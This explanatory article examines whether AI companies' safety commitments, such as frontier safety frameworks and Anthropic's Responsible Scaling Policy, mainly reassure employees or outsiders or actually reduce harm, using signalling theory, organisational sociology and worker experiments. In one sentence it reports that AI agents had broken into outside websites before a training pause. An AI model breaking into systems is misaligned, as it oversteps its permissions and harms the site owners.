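# Safety theatre at AI companies: do safety commitments placate employees or prevent harm?

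## What safety theatre means and which promises it is said of

Safety theatre is a critical term for measures that make people feel someone is dealing with a danger but do little to reduce it. In AI, critics apply it to the few companies that build the most capable models, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. Several of these companies say their own products could cause a catastrophe, and all have made promises about how they will prevent one. Critics say these promises mostly serve to reassure people. One version of the criticism is that they reassure the companies' own employees, many of whom took the job because they were worried about AI and might leave or make trouble if they thought nobody was dealing with the danger.

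Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), first adopted in September 2023, is the usual example. AI Now Institute's *Anthropic loosens safety pledge to compete with its AI peers* quotes Sarah Myers West, who co-directs a research institute critical of the industry, on the common understanding of the policy: Anthropic would stop building its tools if they exceeded its ability to control them. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic ramp up AI warnings as competition heats up* reports that the new version has two columns, one for what the company refuses to do whatever its rivals do, and one for what it thinks the whole industry should avoid but won't commit to avoiding alone. Anyone who joined because of the old pledge has to judge whether Anthropic kept it only while that was easy, as critics will say, or corrected a plan that no longer made sense,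 as defenders will.

### From airports to AI companies

The phrase comes from "security theater", which the security technologist Bruce Schneier used in his book *Beyond Fear* (2003). Popik's *Security Theater* traces the term to a passage there about countermeasures that provide the feeling of security instead of the reality. Schneier has since defined it in two ways. *In Praise of Security Theater* (Schneier, 2007) defines it as "security primarily designed to make you feel more secure". *Beyond Security Theater* (Schneier, 2009) applies it to measures that "make people feel more secure without doing anything to actually improve their security".

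The 2007 definition is about a measure's purpose and the 2009 definition is about its effect, so a measure can meet one without the other. His stock example, the National Guard troops posted with unloaded guns in American airports after the attacks of September 2001, meets both. If a manager in good faith posts a guard at an office door to check ID cards, and the guard never stops anyone dangerous, the measure meets only the 2009 definition. Much of the confusion in the argument about AI companies comes from this difference.

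Schneier doesn't think theatre is always a waste. His 2007 essay starts with the electronic ankle tags that a hospital put on newborns to prevent abduction. Abductors had taken about 233 infants in the United States in 22 years, a risk of roughly 1 in 375,000 per birth, when infant mortality was 1 in 145. The tags did little to reduce any real danger, but they calmed mothers who were more frightened than the facts warranted, and Schneier approved. That defence applies to AI only if the worried employees are overestimating the risk. If they have it about right, reassurance makes their beliefs less accurate, and this is the case Schneier objects to, where a corporation makes people feel safe to avoid the hard work of making them safe. So a verdict on safety theatre depends partly on the size of the danger, which is what people in this field disagree about most.

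Safety theatre can also change what its audience does. *Bruce Schneier's New View on Security Theater*, an article that credits him with coining the term, points out that hijackings were rare both before and after airport checkpoints were introduced, but that a lot of people would not have flown without the checkpoints. Critics of the AI companies suspect that safety promises keep researchers working there in much the same way.

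It is unclear who first applied the phrase to AI. Commenters on online forums where AI safety researchers debate have applied it to Meta, which trained safeguards into its Llama 2 model and then published the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), which let anyone cheaply train the safeguards out again. Better-known critics tend to make the charge in other words. The campaign group Stop AI calls the companies' commitments empty, and the academic Gary Marcus told reporters that their talk of slowing down sounded like "pre-IPO marketing", Daily Sabah reported. Experts quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound alarm on AI safety* (2026) likewise thought that the companies were courting the public and investors and trying to set the terms of their own oversight. None of these criticisms is about employees, and an argument that holds for the public and investors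 may not hold for them.

### Theatre, washing and decoupling

A related accusation is safetywashing, which means presenting a company or its work as safer, or more concerned with safety, than it is. The term is modelled on "greenwashing" by polluters. Unlike safetywashing, theatre doesn't require a misleading picture, only a safety measure and an audience. A company can put on theatre without saying anything false, by publishing and accurately describing tests that miss whatever matters. It can also safetywash without any safety measure, for instance by relabelling ordinary product work as safety research.

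Sociologists use a more neutral term, decoupling, for a gap between an organisation's formal policies and its daily practice, or between its practice and its stated goal. John Meyer and Brian Rowan set out the idea in *Institutionalized Organizations* (1977), arguing that many organisations adopt formal structures because society expects them to. The structures bring legitimacy and resources and help the organisation survive, while the actual work goes on separately. For decades scholars mostly looked for the first kind of gap, between policy and practice. Patricia Bromley and Walter Powell widened the concept in *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk* (2012), and Haack and Schoeneborn give the two forms their usual names in *Is Decoupling Becoming Decoupled from Institutional Theory?* (2014).

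In policy–practice decoupling, an organisation does not follow its own policy. For example, an AI company might promise to test every model before release and then ship one untested. Outsiders have trouble ruling this out. According to *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025), it is often unclear whether AI companies adhere to their own safety frameworks, so people inside and outside the companies may not trust them to.

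In means–ends decoupling, an organisation follows its policy faithfully but does not reduce the harm. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) discusses a machine-learning model that allocated extra care to high-risk patients. Its developers were explicitly worried about bias, and nobody skipped a step or lied. But they used past spending to measure how ill people were, and because Black patients in the United States spend less on care for the same conditions, the model systematically underestimated their needs. Kroll and colleagues think AI companies are prone to the same problem, and describe much auditing and documentation of models as "unvalidated risk-reduction rituals".

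The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that regards advanced AI as a threat to human survival, also accuses the companies of a gap between means and ends. Its paper *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence* (2025) examined five published company documents and argued that they contain no adequate strategy against catastrophe, that their mechanisms leave dangerous gaps, and that the companies communicate in ways that hide the hard problems. Kroll and colleagues fault the same safety work for nearly the opposite reason. They think talk of extinction distracts from how accidents really happen, whereas MIRI thinks the companies do too little about extinction. Unlike a polluter's emissions, an AI company's safety has no agreed unit of measurement, and critics sometimes use "theatre" to mean little more than work on a problem they consider the wrong one.

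A promise can also be too vague for anyone to break. On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed a voluntary accord. Common Dreams' *'As Dangerous As It Is Absurd'* (2026) reports that it has four layers: internal controls, an internal team to check them, outside auditors, and an independent committee of the board. In Nautilus' *"Morally Binding" AI Safety Pledge Mocked* (2026), the law professor Kimberlee Weatherall objects that companies may define safety on their own terms and face no stated consequence for a breach, and the governance researcher Luiza Jarovsky objects that the text never defines "alignment" or "robust internal controls". Without a definition of robust controls, it is hard to see how anyone could show that a company lacked them.

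Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, defends vagueness in early AI safety commitments. He compares them to a minimum viable product, the rough first version that a software firm releases to learn what is wrong with it. He argues that mature risk management could take decades and that AI development will not pause until then. He would rather critics asked how often companies revise their policies and whether they list and then resolve the open questions. Karnofsky helped design Anthropic's original policy, so he is defending his own work, but his test is fair. Its weakness is that a company may also revise a policy to get out of it, so critics have to read the changes as well as count them.

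### The promises at issue

The commitments that attract the charge fall into five groups.

- Frontier safety frameworks: published policies on which dangerous capabilities a company tests for and which safeguards it will then apply.
- Resources for safety teams: a stated share of computing power, or a stated number of staff, for research on making AI safe.
- Boards and trusts with a safety duty: bodies that can in principle overrule or replace executives in the name of the public.
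- Limits on use: purposes, such as mass surveillance or autonomous weapons, for which a company says it will not supply its models.
- Channels for staff concerns: hotlines, protection for whistleblowers, and promises not to silence people who leave.

The main promises are in frontier safety frameworks, which are if-then commitments: if a model can do X, the company must have safeguard Y in place. The testing organisation METR introduced the concept in 2023, and its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists twelve companies that had published a framework by December 2025. A company begins with a threat, such as help with biological weapons, and sets a capability threshold. OpenAI's "High" threshold there is a model that gives a novice with basic technical training meaningful help in making a known biological or chemical threat. Staff test the model during training, before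 release and afterwards, and they are meant to draw out everything it can do, because a half-hearted test makes a model look harmless. If the model reaches the threshold, the company must protect its weights from theft and restrict what users can get out of it. If those safeguards aren't ready, the company delays the release. At a higher threshold, which OpenAI calls "Critical", the company needs safeguards even to continue developing the model.

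METR found that nine of the twelve frameworks contained conditions for halting deployment and eight for halting development. All twelve included provisions for changing the framework. The same company usually sets the threshold, runs the test and interprets the result. Gallagher, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, expects this arrangement to fail under competition even when nobody involved is negligent. California's Senate Bill 53 now requires large developers to publish a framework and comply with it, though they still set the thresholds themselves.

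### Why employees are an unusual audience

Unlike airline passengers, who cannot read the threat assessments and have little influence over the airline, AI researchers know how the models work and can often see what their employer does. There are also very few of them. Mint's *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?* reports a commissioned estimate from the firm Glass.ai, which searched LinkedIn profiles, company websites and news articles and found 373 people working full time on safety at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, out of more than 11,000 employees. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic said the figure was too low but declined to give a better one. Even if the true number is three times as high, a few dozen departures would hurt the companies.

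Employees can also work elsewhere. Dario Amodei left OpenAI in 2021, saying it had become too commercial, and co-founded Anthropic, which now competes with it. Some employees care enough about safety to risk or give up a lot of money. *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, gives two examples. Daniel Kokotajlo refused to sign a non-disparagement clause, a promise not to criticise the company, when he left OpenAI in 2024, although refusing could have cost him $2 million in shares. Jacob Coxon probably gave up millions when he quit Anthropic in September 2026.

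All this means that losing employees would hurt the company, and that they should be difficult to fool. But they also have unusually strong reasons to want to believe the company's promises, because if the promises are good, they can stay and keep their shares, colleagues and interesting problems.

### Three questions inside one accusation

People who call a promise theatre usually mean that leaders intended it to placate people, that it did placate them, and that it reduced no harm. Any of these can be true without the others. Executives may sincerely write a policy that comforts everyone, including themselves, but reduces no harm. They may also sign a policy only for show and then find that the staff insist that the company follow it.

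The best evidence of what leaders intended would be private messages, drafts, board minutes and testimony under oath, but little of it is public. What people said before they had anything to sell is some help. *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* dates Amodei's first discussion of the risk from superintelligence to 2013, eight years before Anthropic existed. That is strong evidence against the idea that he invented the fear as marketing, but it is little help in judging whether he meant to keep a particular promise. A gap between promise and practice doesn't prove a plan to deceive, either. Crilly, Zollo and Hansen (2012), in *Faking It or Muddling Through?*, drew on 359 interviews in and around 17 multinational corporations and found that practice diverged from policy for different reasons in firms under identical pressure. Where responses arose locally, without coordination across the firm,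 some were deliberate and others emerged without a plan. Similarly, an AI company could break a promise without anyone deciding to, if one team writes the policy and another sets the launch date.

Judging how safety commitments affect staff requires knowing why people joined, stayed or left. Surveys and interviews would help, as would a cluster of resignations after a broken promise, if compared with the industry's usual high turnover. Most of the existing evidence is testimony from people who left. David Robinson, for example, led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports until he resigned in the autumn of 2026. In an essay quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, he described himself as joining a parade of former colleagues. Such testimony leaves out the employees who were reassured, since they stayed and have no reason to write about leaving.

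Harm is the hardest to judge, because the catastrophes that the promises address have not happened and nobody can count the ones that a policy prevented. Outside reviewers can establish whether a company followed its framework, but they need a separate review to judge whether the framework was any good. Headcounts like Glass.ai's measure effort. Better evidence would be a company giving up something it wanted, such as a release date or a customer, when only the written promise required it. The Los Angeles Times reported that when reporters asked OpenAI about its motives in September 2026, its spokesperson pointed to a recent pause in training its most advanced models. Such a pause delays a company's work, but this one came after months in which AI agents had broken into outside websites, so embarrassment could explain it as well as any policy could.

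## Who a safety promise is addressed to: staff or the outside world

A company gives better evidence of good faith when it holds back a profitable product to comply with its safety policy than when it only publishes the policy. The usual explanation comes from Michael Spence's *Job Market Signaling* (1973), an economics article about employers who can't tell able job applicants from less able ones.

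In Spence's simplest example, an able worker is worth 2 to an employer and a less able worker is worth 1. Education teaches nothing useful, but less able people find it harder, so an amount y costs them y and costs able people only y/2. Suppose employers pay 2 to everyone who reaches a standard y* and 1 to everyone else. Reaching the standard then raises pay by 1, which exceeds the cost for less able people only if y* is below 1, and for able people only if y* is below 2. If the standard is between 1 and 2, only able people reach it, and employers are right to treat it as a sign of ability.

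Education works as a signal only if it costs the two groups different amounts. If it cost everyone the same, everyone would make the same choice and employers would learn nothing, however expensive it was. So a costly signal is an act that an insincere company would find too expensive to copy. A rich company can spend a lot on a safety team to improve its products or its image, and in that case the spending is weak evidence that it is sincere.

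Cheap talk is a statement that the speaker gives up nothing to make and that nobody can enforce. It still tells the listener something when both want the same thing, as when a driver signals a left turn to the car behind. It tells the listener much less when the speaker wants to be believed whether or not the statement is true. An AI company recruiting researchers who worry about safety is in that position, because it wants to hire them whether or not its promises are sincere.

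Publishing a safety policy does little to show that a company is sincere, because an insincere company can also afford to write one and run the tests. Following the policy requires a real sacrifice only if a model later crosses one of the policy's thresholds before the safeguards are ready.

### What an engineer can learn from a promise

The numbers in this example are invented. An engineer thinks there is a 50% chance that her company is sincere, meaning that it would accept a serious loss to keep its safety policy. A sincere company would announce such a policy with probability 0.95. An insincere one would announce it with probability 0.90, because its rivals all have one. When the company announces its policy, Bayes' rule gives her new estimate:

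(0.5 × 0.95) / (0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.90) = 0.475 / 0.925 ≈ 51%

She has learned almost nothing. Suppose a model then crosses a threshold before the safeguards are ready. A sincere company would delay the release with probability 0.6, since even sincere people find excuses, and an insincere one with probability 0.1. If the company delays, Bayes' rule raises her estimate that it is sincere from 50% to 0.30 / 0.35, or about 86%. If it releases the model on time, her estimate should drop to about 31%.

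The same numbers help explain why companies announce policies at all. If this company had announced nothing, her estimate would have fallen to 0.05 / 0.15, or about 33%. Once every serious company has a policy, having one earns almost no trust, but it still prevents a large loss of trust.

Her 86% depends on the assumption that insincere companies rarely delay. But companies also postpone releases because the product is buggy or they are short of computing power. If an insincere company had a 40% chance of delaying for reasons like these, the delay should bring her estimate only to 60%. If no model has ever crossed a threshold, she has only the announcement as evidence, and years of unbroken compliance should barely change her initial estimate.

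### What a promise is worth to the company

Another invented example shows the company's side of the bargain. Suppose a safety promise prevents 15 departures, each of which would have cost the company $2 million in recruitment and lost work. The promise is then worth $30 million to the company, but if the company ever has to act on it, doing so will cost $1 billion in delayed revenue.

With a 1% chance of that happening, the expected cost is $10 million and the promise is financially worth making. With a 50% chance, the expected cost is $500 million, and a company that cared only about money would never make it. The break-even point is 3%. Such a company would therefore make promises about remote dangers freely and avoid promises about next year's model. As its models approached a threshold, it would begin to want to get out of promises it had made when the threshold was far away.

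The right to amend a promise changes this calculation. If the company can rewrite its policy when keeping it becomes expensive, and the worst consequence is that the same 15 people leave after all, it loses at most $30 million instead of $1 billion. At a 50% chance of binding, the expected cost is $15 million, so the promise is again worth making. Even if the company knew for certain that it would have to back out, it would lose nothing by promising, and it would keep the 15 people in the meantime.

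The easier it is to amend a policy, the more readily an insincere company will announce one, and the less the engineer can learn from the announcement. All twelve frameworks METR reviewed can be amended. That alone doesn't count against the companies, because a sincere company would also want the right to amend its policy when nobody knows yet where the thresholds should be and locking in a mistake could do harm.

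Someone judging a safety promise should look at how hard it is to amend. If changes took effect only after a year's notice, an insincere company would have to keep an inconvenient promise for another year. If an outside body had to approve changes, the company might never escape the promise. Staff reactions can also make a retreat expensive. Suppose 40 employees would leave in anger if the company retreated, at a cost of $80 million. If there is a 50% chance that the promise will become inconvenient enough for the company to retreat, the expected cost is $40 million. That is more than the $30 million the promise was worth to the company, so it would do better not to make the promise.

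Even a company with no interest in safety could have good reason to make the promises that AI companies make, so the existence of the promises doesn't establish their purpose. None of this shows that any executive has made such a calculation.

### The case that staff are a secondary audience

The $30 million that the invented company gains through its staff is small compared with what it could gain from outsiders. If its promise also lowers by ten percentage points the chance of a law that would cost it $5 billion, that reduction is worth $500 million, and the staff account for less than 6% of the total gain. The main reason to doubt that safety promises are about employees is that legislators, customers and investors can help or harm a company far more than a few dozen researchers can.

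Each of these groups has a use for a published safety policy. A company that has one can tell legislators that it is already dealing with the danger. If they legislate anyway, they can use its policy as a first draft, and California's Senate Bill 53 requires much of what the leading companies were already doing. A bank or hospital that buys AI services wants to show that it picked a careful supplier. Investors want to know that a scandal won't destroy the company, but they also don't want a safety policy to stop it releasing products, so a policy that sounds firm but rarely restricts the company suits them well.

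Some promises name an outside audience. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised governments that they would publish safety frameworks before the next summit, in Paris the following February. A framework written to meet that deadline is hard to explain as a message to the company's own engineers. Anthropic published its first policy eight months before Seoul, so that policy is harder to explain as a promise to outsiders. The view that safety promises are addressed to the outside world probably fits the companies that followed better than those that went first.

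Research on American employment law supports this reading, because it shows outsiders rewarding formal policies without checking whether they work. Talking About Organizations' *Organizations and Law*, discussing a 1992 article by the sociologist Lauren Edelman, explains that the Civil Rights Act of 1964 prohibited discrimination at work but didn't clearly define it, so employers had to work out for themselves what compliance meant. They responded with policies and procedures. In *Working Law*, Edelman argues that many of these are largely symbolic and leave old patterns of discrimination in place, but that lawyers and judges still adopt the employers' idea of compliance.

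*When “Best Practices” Win, Employees Lose* tests the effect in court by statistically analysing a representative sample of federal judges' opinions from the first 35 years after the Act. Employers were much more likely to win when judges took the presence of such structures as evidence that the employer had not discriminated, without examining whether the structures worked. Some of that may be selection, since judges may not look closely at a policy when the employee's case is weak anyway. The same incentive exists outside discrimination law. Krawiec's *Cosmetic Compliance and the Failure of Negotiated Governance* finds that environmental, securities and health care law, among others, also reduce or remove the liability of firms that can show "effective" internal compliance structures. It finds little evidence that the structures reduce misconduct, and growing evidence that they don't.

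Conditions in AI safety also seem to encourage symbolic compliance. According to a review of her book, Edelman names three conditions that encourage it: ambiguous law, no clear measure of outcomes, and intermediaries who interpret the law for everyone else. The voluntary accord of September 2026 doesn't define the "robust internal controls" it asks for, and nobody has an agreed measure of how safe an AI company is. Lawyers, consultants and evaluators are building a profession around telling companies what a good framework contains.

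The parallel is weaker in the courts. Thousands of victims of discrimination have sued, so employers had years of verdicts to learn from, but a catastrophe that hasn't happened has no victims who could sue. For now, a symbolic policy would mostly benefit an AI company by keeping legislators from passing laws, and that effect is much harder to observe than a verdict.

Edelman, Krieger and colleagues find in *When organizations rule* that grievance procedures and anti-harassment policies became symbols of compliance inside organisations first. The view that such policies are aimed at outsiders doesn't explain this well. If AI follows the same course, a company's own staff may be the first to take the existence of a safety policy as proof of safety, whoever the policy was meant for.

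### Whether workers respond to claims of good conduct

A company can placate employees with safety commitments only if employees respond to what it says about itself. Nobody has tested this experimentally at an AI company, but economists and management researchers have run several experiments on ordinary workers, using claims about corporate social responsibility.

*Social Responsibility Messages and Worker Wage Requirements* (Burbano, 2016) reports two experiments. In the first, Burbano posed as a fictitious company and recruited 500 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small jobs for small payments. While they waited to hear whether they qualified for a one-minute task, most of them read about the company's charitable giving, and a control group read nothing. Burbano then asked for the lowest payment they would accept, up to 30 cents, and set the real payment at random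 so that nobody could gain by exaggerating. Removing careless and duplicate answers left 434 people. Those who had read about the charitable giving asked for 14.0 cents on average and the control group for 15.8, a difference that is only marginally significant.

Workers with perfect approval ratings normally wanted about 7 cents more than the others, and the message cut that gap by about 6 cents. Burbano also asked people how they had interpreted the message. Those who took it as a sign that the company would treat its workers well had asked for almost 4 cents less than those who didn't. Once she allowed for that, feeling good about the charity made no clear difference. These are correlations, but they suggest that people used the message to guess how the company would treat them.

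Her second experiment used a real start-up company, which advertised data-entry jobs on Elance, a freelance marketplace. Half the applicants saw a short statement that the company wanted to have a positive impact on the community and the environment, and hoped that applicants would support its efforts. The statement gave no figures and made no commitment. Applicants who saw it bid $73 on average, while the others bid $131.

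That is a 44% discount in return for cheap talk, which is hard to reconcile with the engineer who moved from 50% to 51%. But only 79 people bid, and a few very high bids in the control group account for much of the gap. Removing the top and bottom 2% of bids and controlling for some differences between applicants reduces the gap to about $33. The statement also promised customers excellent service, and Burbano can't separate the effect of that promise from the rest. Still, some effect remains in every version of the analysis, so real people probably give cheap talk more weight than they would if they followed Bayes' rule.

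Hedblom, Hickman and List (2019), in *Toward an Understanding of Corporate Social Responsibility*, studied who applies for a job and how they work once hired. The researchers founded a real data-entry firm, advertised in 12 American cities, and sent 1,103 interested people a letter offering either $11 or $15 an hour. Some letters had four extra sentences explaining, truthfully, that the firm worked for charitable clients at cost.

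| Share of people who applied | $11 an hour | $15 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary letter | 30.1% | 40.8% |
| Letter with the charitable claim | 38.2% | 49.4% |

The four sentences raised applications by about 24%, and the extra $4 an hour raised them by about 32%. The firm then hired 170 of the applicants for ten days. The researchers estimate that those who had answered the charitable letter were naturally about 15% faster, and they were also somewhat more accurate. On alternate days, everyone saw a reminder that the day's work was for a non-profit client, and they then spent 24% less time on each item and 43% less time idle between items, with almost no loss of accuracy. Hedblom and colleagues calculate that a social-responsibility programme costing $1 million a year would pay for itself through better recruits alone in a firm with 411 or more such workers.

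Other field experiments found similar effects. Burbano (2019), in *Getting Gig Workers to Do More by Doing Good*, found that a message about charitable giving made freelancers on two platforms more willing to do extra work, and that the most public-spirited freelancers responded most. But Hedblom and colleagues mention a study by List and Momeni in which claims of social responsibility led some employees to misbehave.

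These results apply only partly to AI companies, but the direction of the effect is probably the same. Researchers who joined a company because they fear what AI could do are at least as public-spirited as the average freelancer, and the employees most worth keeping may respond most, as the best workers did on Mechanical Turk.

We can infer almost nothing about AI researchers from the size of these effects. A freelancer deciding whether to take $50 off a bid is in a very different position from an engineer with millions of dollars in shares. The freelancers knew only what they had just read about the employer, whereas an AI researcher can watch the company for years and talk to the people who run the tests. The experiments also measured applications, bids and effort over a few days, and did not test whether a promise stops someone from resigning.

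A safety promise also differs from a charity pledge because it concerns the company's main product. Giving to charity is optional for a data-entry firm, and a worwho learns that the firm exaggerated its giving has lost a pleasant feeling. A researcher who wrongly relied on a safety promise may have spent years helping to build something that she thinks is dangerous. That risk should make her check the promise more carefully and be angrier if it fails. If Burbano is right that workers read such claims as evidence of how the employer will treat them, a broken safety promise could also make her doubt what the company has told her about her shares or her contract.

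### What would tell the two readings apart

If a promise is mainly for employees, the company should handle it differently from one that is mainly for outsiders.

| | Staff are the main audience | The outside world is the main audience |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | During a hiring drive, or after resignations and internal protests | Before a summit, a hearing, a vote on a bill, a funding round or a stock-market listing |
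| Wording | Technical and specific: test methods, shares of computing power, rights to object | Broad or legal, with phrases from bills and industry standards |
| What staff hear first | They see drafts, comment on them, and learn of changes before the public does | They learn of the promise or the change with everyone else |
| When the company drops it | When the people who cared about it have left, or are easy to replace | When the bill fails, the contract is signed, or customers and investors object |

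Timing is the easiest of these to check and probably the least useful. AI companies raise money, hire people and face new bills so often that almost any promise comes shortly before one of these events. Wording is a little more useful, but a document may be technical because its purpose requires it, whoever the audience is.

Telling staff first is ambiguous for a similar reason. A company that wanted to placate its researchers would show them drafts, but so would one that wanted the policy to work, because researchers know the most about the models. It is more informative if employees learn from the news that their company has weakened a promise, since it is then hard to argue that the company was taking care to placate them.

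The end of a promise should reveal the most about whom it was for, because the company has had to decide which audience it is willing to disappoint. But competition makes this evidence hard to interpret. When a rival releases a better model, every safety promise becomes harder to keep, and a company might drop one whether it was for staff, for legislators or for neither. A case where only one audience changed would help, for example if a company abandoned a promise just after a bill failed, while its researchers were as worried and as scarce as ever.

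It is easier to tell whom a promise is meant for when only one audience can see it. A company that makes a commitment only at a staff meeting can't be trying to impress legislators, and one that makes it only in a regulatory filing isn't trying to keep its engineers. If companies make many promises only to staff, and spend money to keep them, that would be good evidence that they care what their staff think. But outsiders seldom learn about internal promises until somebody leaks them, usually because the company broke one.

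### One promise for two audiences

Sociological research suggests that companies need not choose between the two audiences. Meyer and Rowan, in *Institutionalized Organizations*, repeatedly name "internal participants" and "external constituents" together as the people whose commitment an organisation gains by adopting the structures society expects. Their examples include safety departments and No Smoking signs, which a company needs to avoid charges of negligence, whether or not anyone enforces them. Another is the economic forecast that nobody reads or believes, which still reassures investors, customers and staff about a plan and helps managers show that they were prudent if the plan fails.

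Meyer and Rowan also write that an organisation without the expected structures loses outside support, and its "internal dissidents" become stronger. An AI company without a safety framework would have trouble with both legislators and its own worried researchers because both could point to the missing framework, and a single document removes that objection for both groups.

Their article is theoretical and reports no measurements. It describes organisations copying rules that everyone already takes for granted. Nobody took AI safety frameworks for granted in 2023, so the theory fits the twelfth company to publish one much better than it fits the first. The theory also predicts that ceremony matters most where outsiders can't easily judge the product, as with schools, and least where they can, as with factories. Customers can quickly judge whether an AI company's model writes good code, as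 they could a factory's product, but they can't tell how close the model came to causing a disaster. One would therefore expect the company to run its engineering tightly and its safety work more loosely.

A company that addresses its audiences separately can give each a different account. Kroll and colleagues describe how Boeing, under commercial pressure, persuaded regulators that a new subsystem in its 737 MAX-8 needed little further scrutiny because a similar one had performed well in a military tanker. The two versions differed in important ways, but nobody explained the differences to the pilots, and a series of fatal accidents followed. If the regulators and pilots had read the same full description, one group might have noticed what the other missed.

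A public promise can bind a company to its staff even if the company wrote it for someone else. A manager who reassures researchers in private can tell each of them something slightly different and later remember it differently. A published policy has fixed wording and a date. Every employee can quote it and knows that every colleague can too, so an objection no longer depends on one person's memory of a meeting. If the company breaks the policy, journalists and customers can see the breach as well, and in California the state government can enforce the framework.

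These outside penalties make the promise a better signal to the staff. A company that breaks a private assurance loses only the goodwill of the people who heard it, but one that breaks a public promise may also lose a contract or be sued, so an insincere company has more reason not to make one publicly. The staff also make the promise more credible to outsiders. A legislator can't see inside the company, but knows that several hundred people can, and that some of them would resign or go to the press over a flagrant lie.

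All of this depends on the promise being specific enough to break. Investors want the company to keep releasing models, and many of the researchers want it to stop if the models become dangerous. A company that has to address both in one document can make a clear promise and disappoint one group, or it can promise "appropriate measures", which each group can interpret as the commitment it wanted.

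## The case that safety promises keep employees in place

A promise vague enough to please both investors and worried researchers costs a company little, and it may be enough to stop the researchers leaving. The argument that safety promises work this way has five steps:

1. An AI company needs people who fear what it is building.
2. Those people need a reason to stay.
3. A promise that the company can later revise gives them one cheaply.
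4. They cannot easily check whether the promise is reducing the danger.
5. So the company can keep both the promise and the people without reducing the danger.

This argument is about what could happen. Most of the evidence on whether it does happen concerns Anthropic, which presents itself as the most safety-conscious of the leading AI companies and has attracted many people who take the danger seriously.

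### Why a company would need worried people

The AI industry as a whole probably doesn't need employees who are worried about AI. A company can train a model without them. Full-time safety staff are a small fraction of the workforce by any estimate, and many good engineers think talk of catastrophe is overblown.

The case is more plausible for Anthropic, where employees who worry about safety also build the products. Mikhail Samin, who published an essay criticizing the company in November 2025, writes that Anthropic uses its talent as a selling point with investors and has claimed that it can do what OpenAI does for a tenth of the cost. If good engineers go there because of its mission, losing their trust would hurt its models as well as its safety research.

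A reputation for safety can help fill ordinary jobs too. 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that advises people on careers that do a lot of good, has advertised jobs at OpenAI and Anthropic on its job board. One critic complained to its staff that the board, which described its jobs as handpicked to help with the world's most pressing problems, included IT support at OpenAI and a "prompt engineer and librarian" at Anthropic. 80,000 Hours removed one of the jobs he had flagged. A defender replied that the board mostly lists roles with at least some connection to safety. Even so, it is hard to imagine a non-profit like this advertising an IT job at an AI company with no reputation for caring about safety.

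Anthropic seems not to have depended on safety-minded investors for money. Jaan Tallinn, an early investor who gives a lot to AI safety work, is confident that the founders could have raised as much from ordinary venture capitalists. He thinks that having investors who cared about safety may have helped with early recruitment.

Worried employees may not need a promise to stay. They have salaries, shares and colleagues they like, and many believe that less careful people would otherwise build the technology. An employee on Anthropic's alignment team, which works on making models behave as intended, says most people he talks to think the situation would be worse if Anthropic didn't exist. Someone who believes that can stay even if the company repeatedly breaks its promises, as long as they think its rivals are worse.

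But the belief that rivals are worse doesn't limit what the company may do. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), worries that it will become an excuse for taking almost any risk. A promise to stop at some point does set a limit, because it lets employees say how far the company will go to compete. So even people who stay because they think Anthropic is the least bad AI company have some use for a promise.

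### The promise not to advance the frontier

The easiest promise to make, of those critics attribute to Anthropic, is one that the company doesn't seem to have published. In 2022 and 2023, some people who worried about AI understood that Anthropic would not advance the capability frontier, meaning it would not release a model clearly better than any rival's. They cared because a better model from one company makes the others hurry. If Anthropic held back, it could study very capable models without speeding up the race.

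Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and an early investor in Anthropic, was one of them. According to a commenter on the forum post *Anthropic AI made the right call* (2024), he came away from talking to Amodei believing in a "commitment to not meaningfully advance the frontier with a launch". Gwern, a pseudonymous writer on AI, talked to Amodei in late October 2022 and understood that Anthropic would train models at or beyond the frontier for its own research, release only second-best ones, and wait for someone else to move before catching up. Samin also names Nishad Singh, a former executive of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, which had invested in Anthropic too, but he doesn't identify his source.

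Anthropic's first releases fitted this understanding. It trained the first version of its model Claude in the spring of 2022 and kept it back for safety research, and Claude 2 was weaker than OpenAI's GPT-4. In March 2024 Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus and said the model outperformed its peers on most common benchmarks. People who had relied on the promise accused the company of breaking it.

Some employees answered that holding back had been a priority at the time but never a commitment. Evan Hubinger, a senior safety researcher at Anthropic, went further in the comments on *Anthropic AI made the right call*. He had talked regularly to senior staff before he joined and had never heard the idea from any of them. He recalled hearing it only once, from an outsider who had heard it from another outsider. He blamed an honest miscommunication and "a game of telephone". Another commenter replied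 that a different employee remembered the idea as widespread in 2022. Hubinger disputed this and said that staff had only talked, as general strategy, about thinking carefully before releasing anything. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum that hosted much of this argument, had talked to more of the people involved and offered to bet that it was not a miscommunication.

There are many possible explanations. Moskovitz and Gwern may have mistaken Amodei's description of his current plans for a promise. Amodei may have explained himself badly, or he may have meant what he said and changed his mind after ChatGPT set off a commercial race at the end of 2022. He may have chosen words that would reassure a major backer without binding the company. He may have lied or deceived himself. A commenter on *Anthropic AI made the right call* describes another possibility, that staff noticed the misunderstanding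 and didn't correct it because it was good for the company.

The listeners are unlikely to have misheard, because two very different people came away from separate conversations with much the same idea. But nobody has produced a written promise, and Hubinger's experience suggests that the reassurance didn't reach everyone. Critics also point to a leaked investor pitch in which Anthropic predicted that the companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 would get too far ahead for anyone to catch up. That looks like the opposite of holding back, although Gwern notes that a company could be far ahead in private and still release only its second-best model. The best guess is probably that Anthropic intended to hold back, dropped the plan when the market changed, and didn't tell the people who were relying on it.

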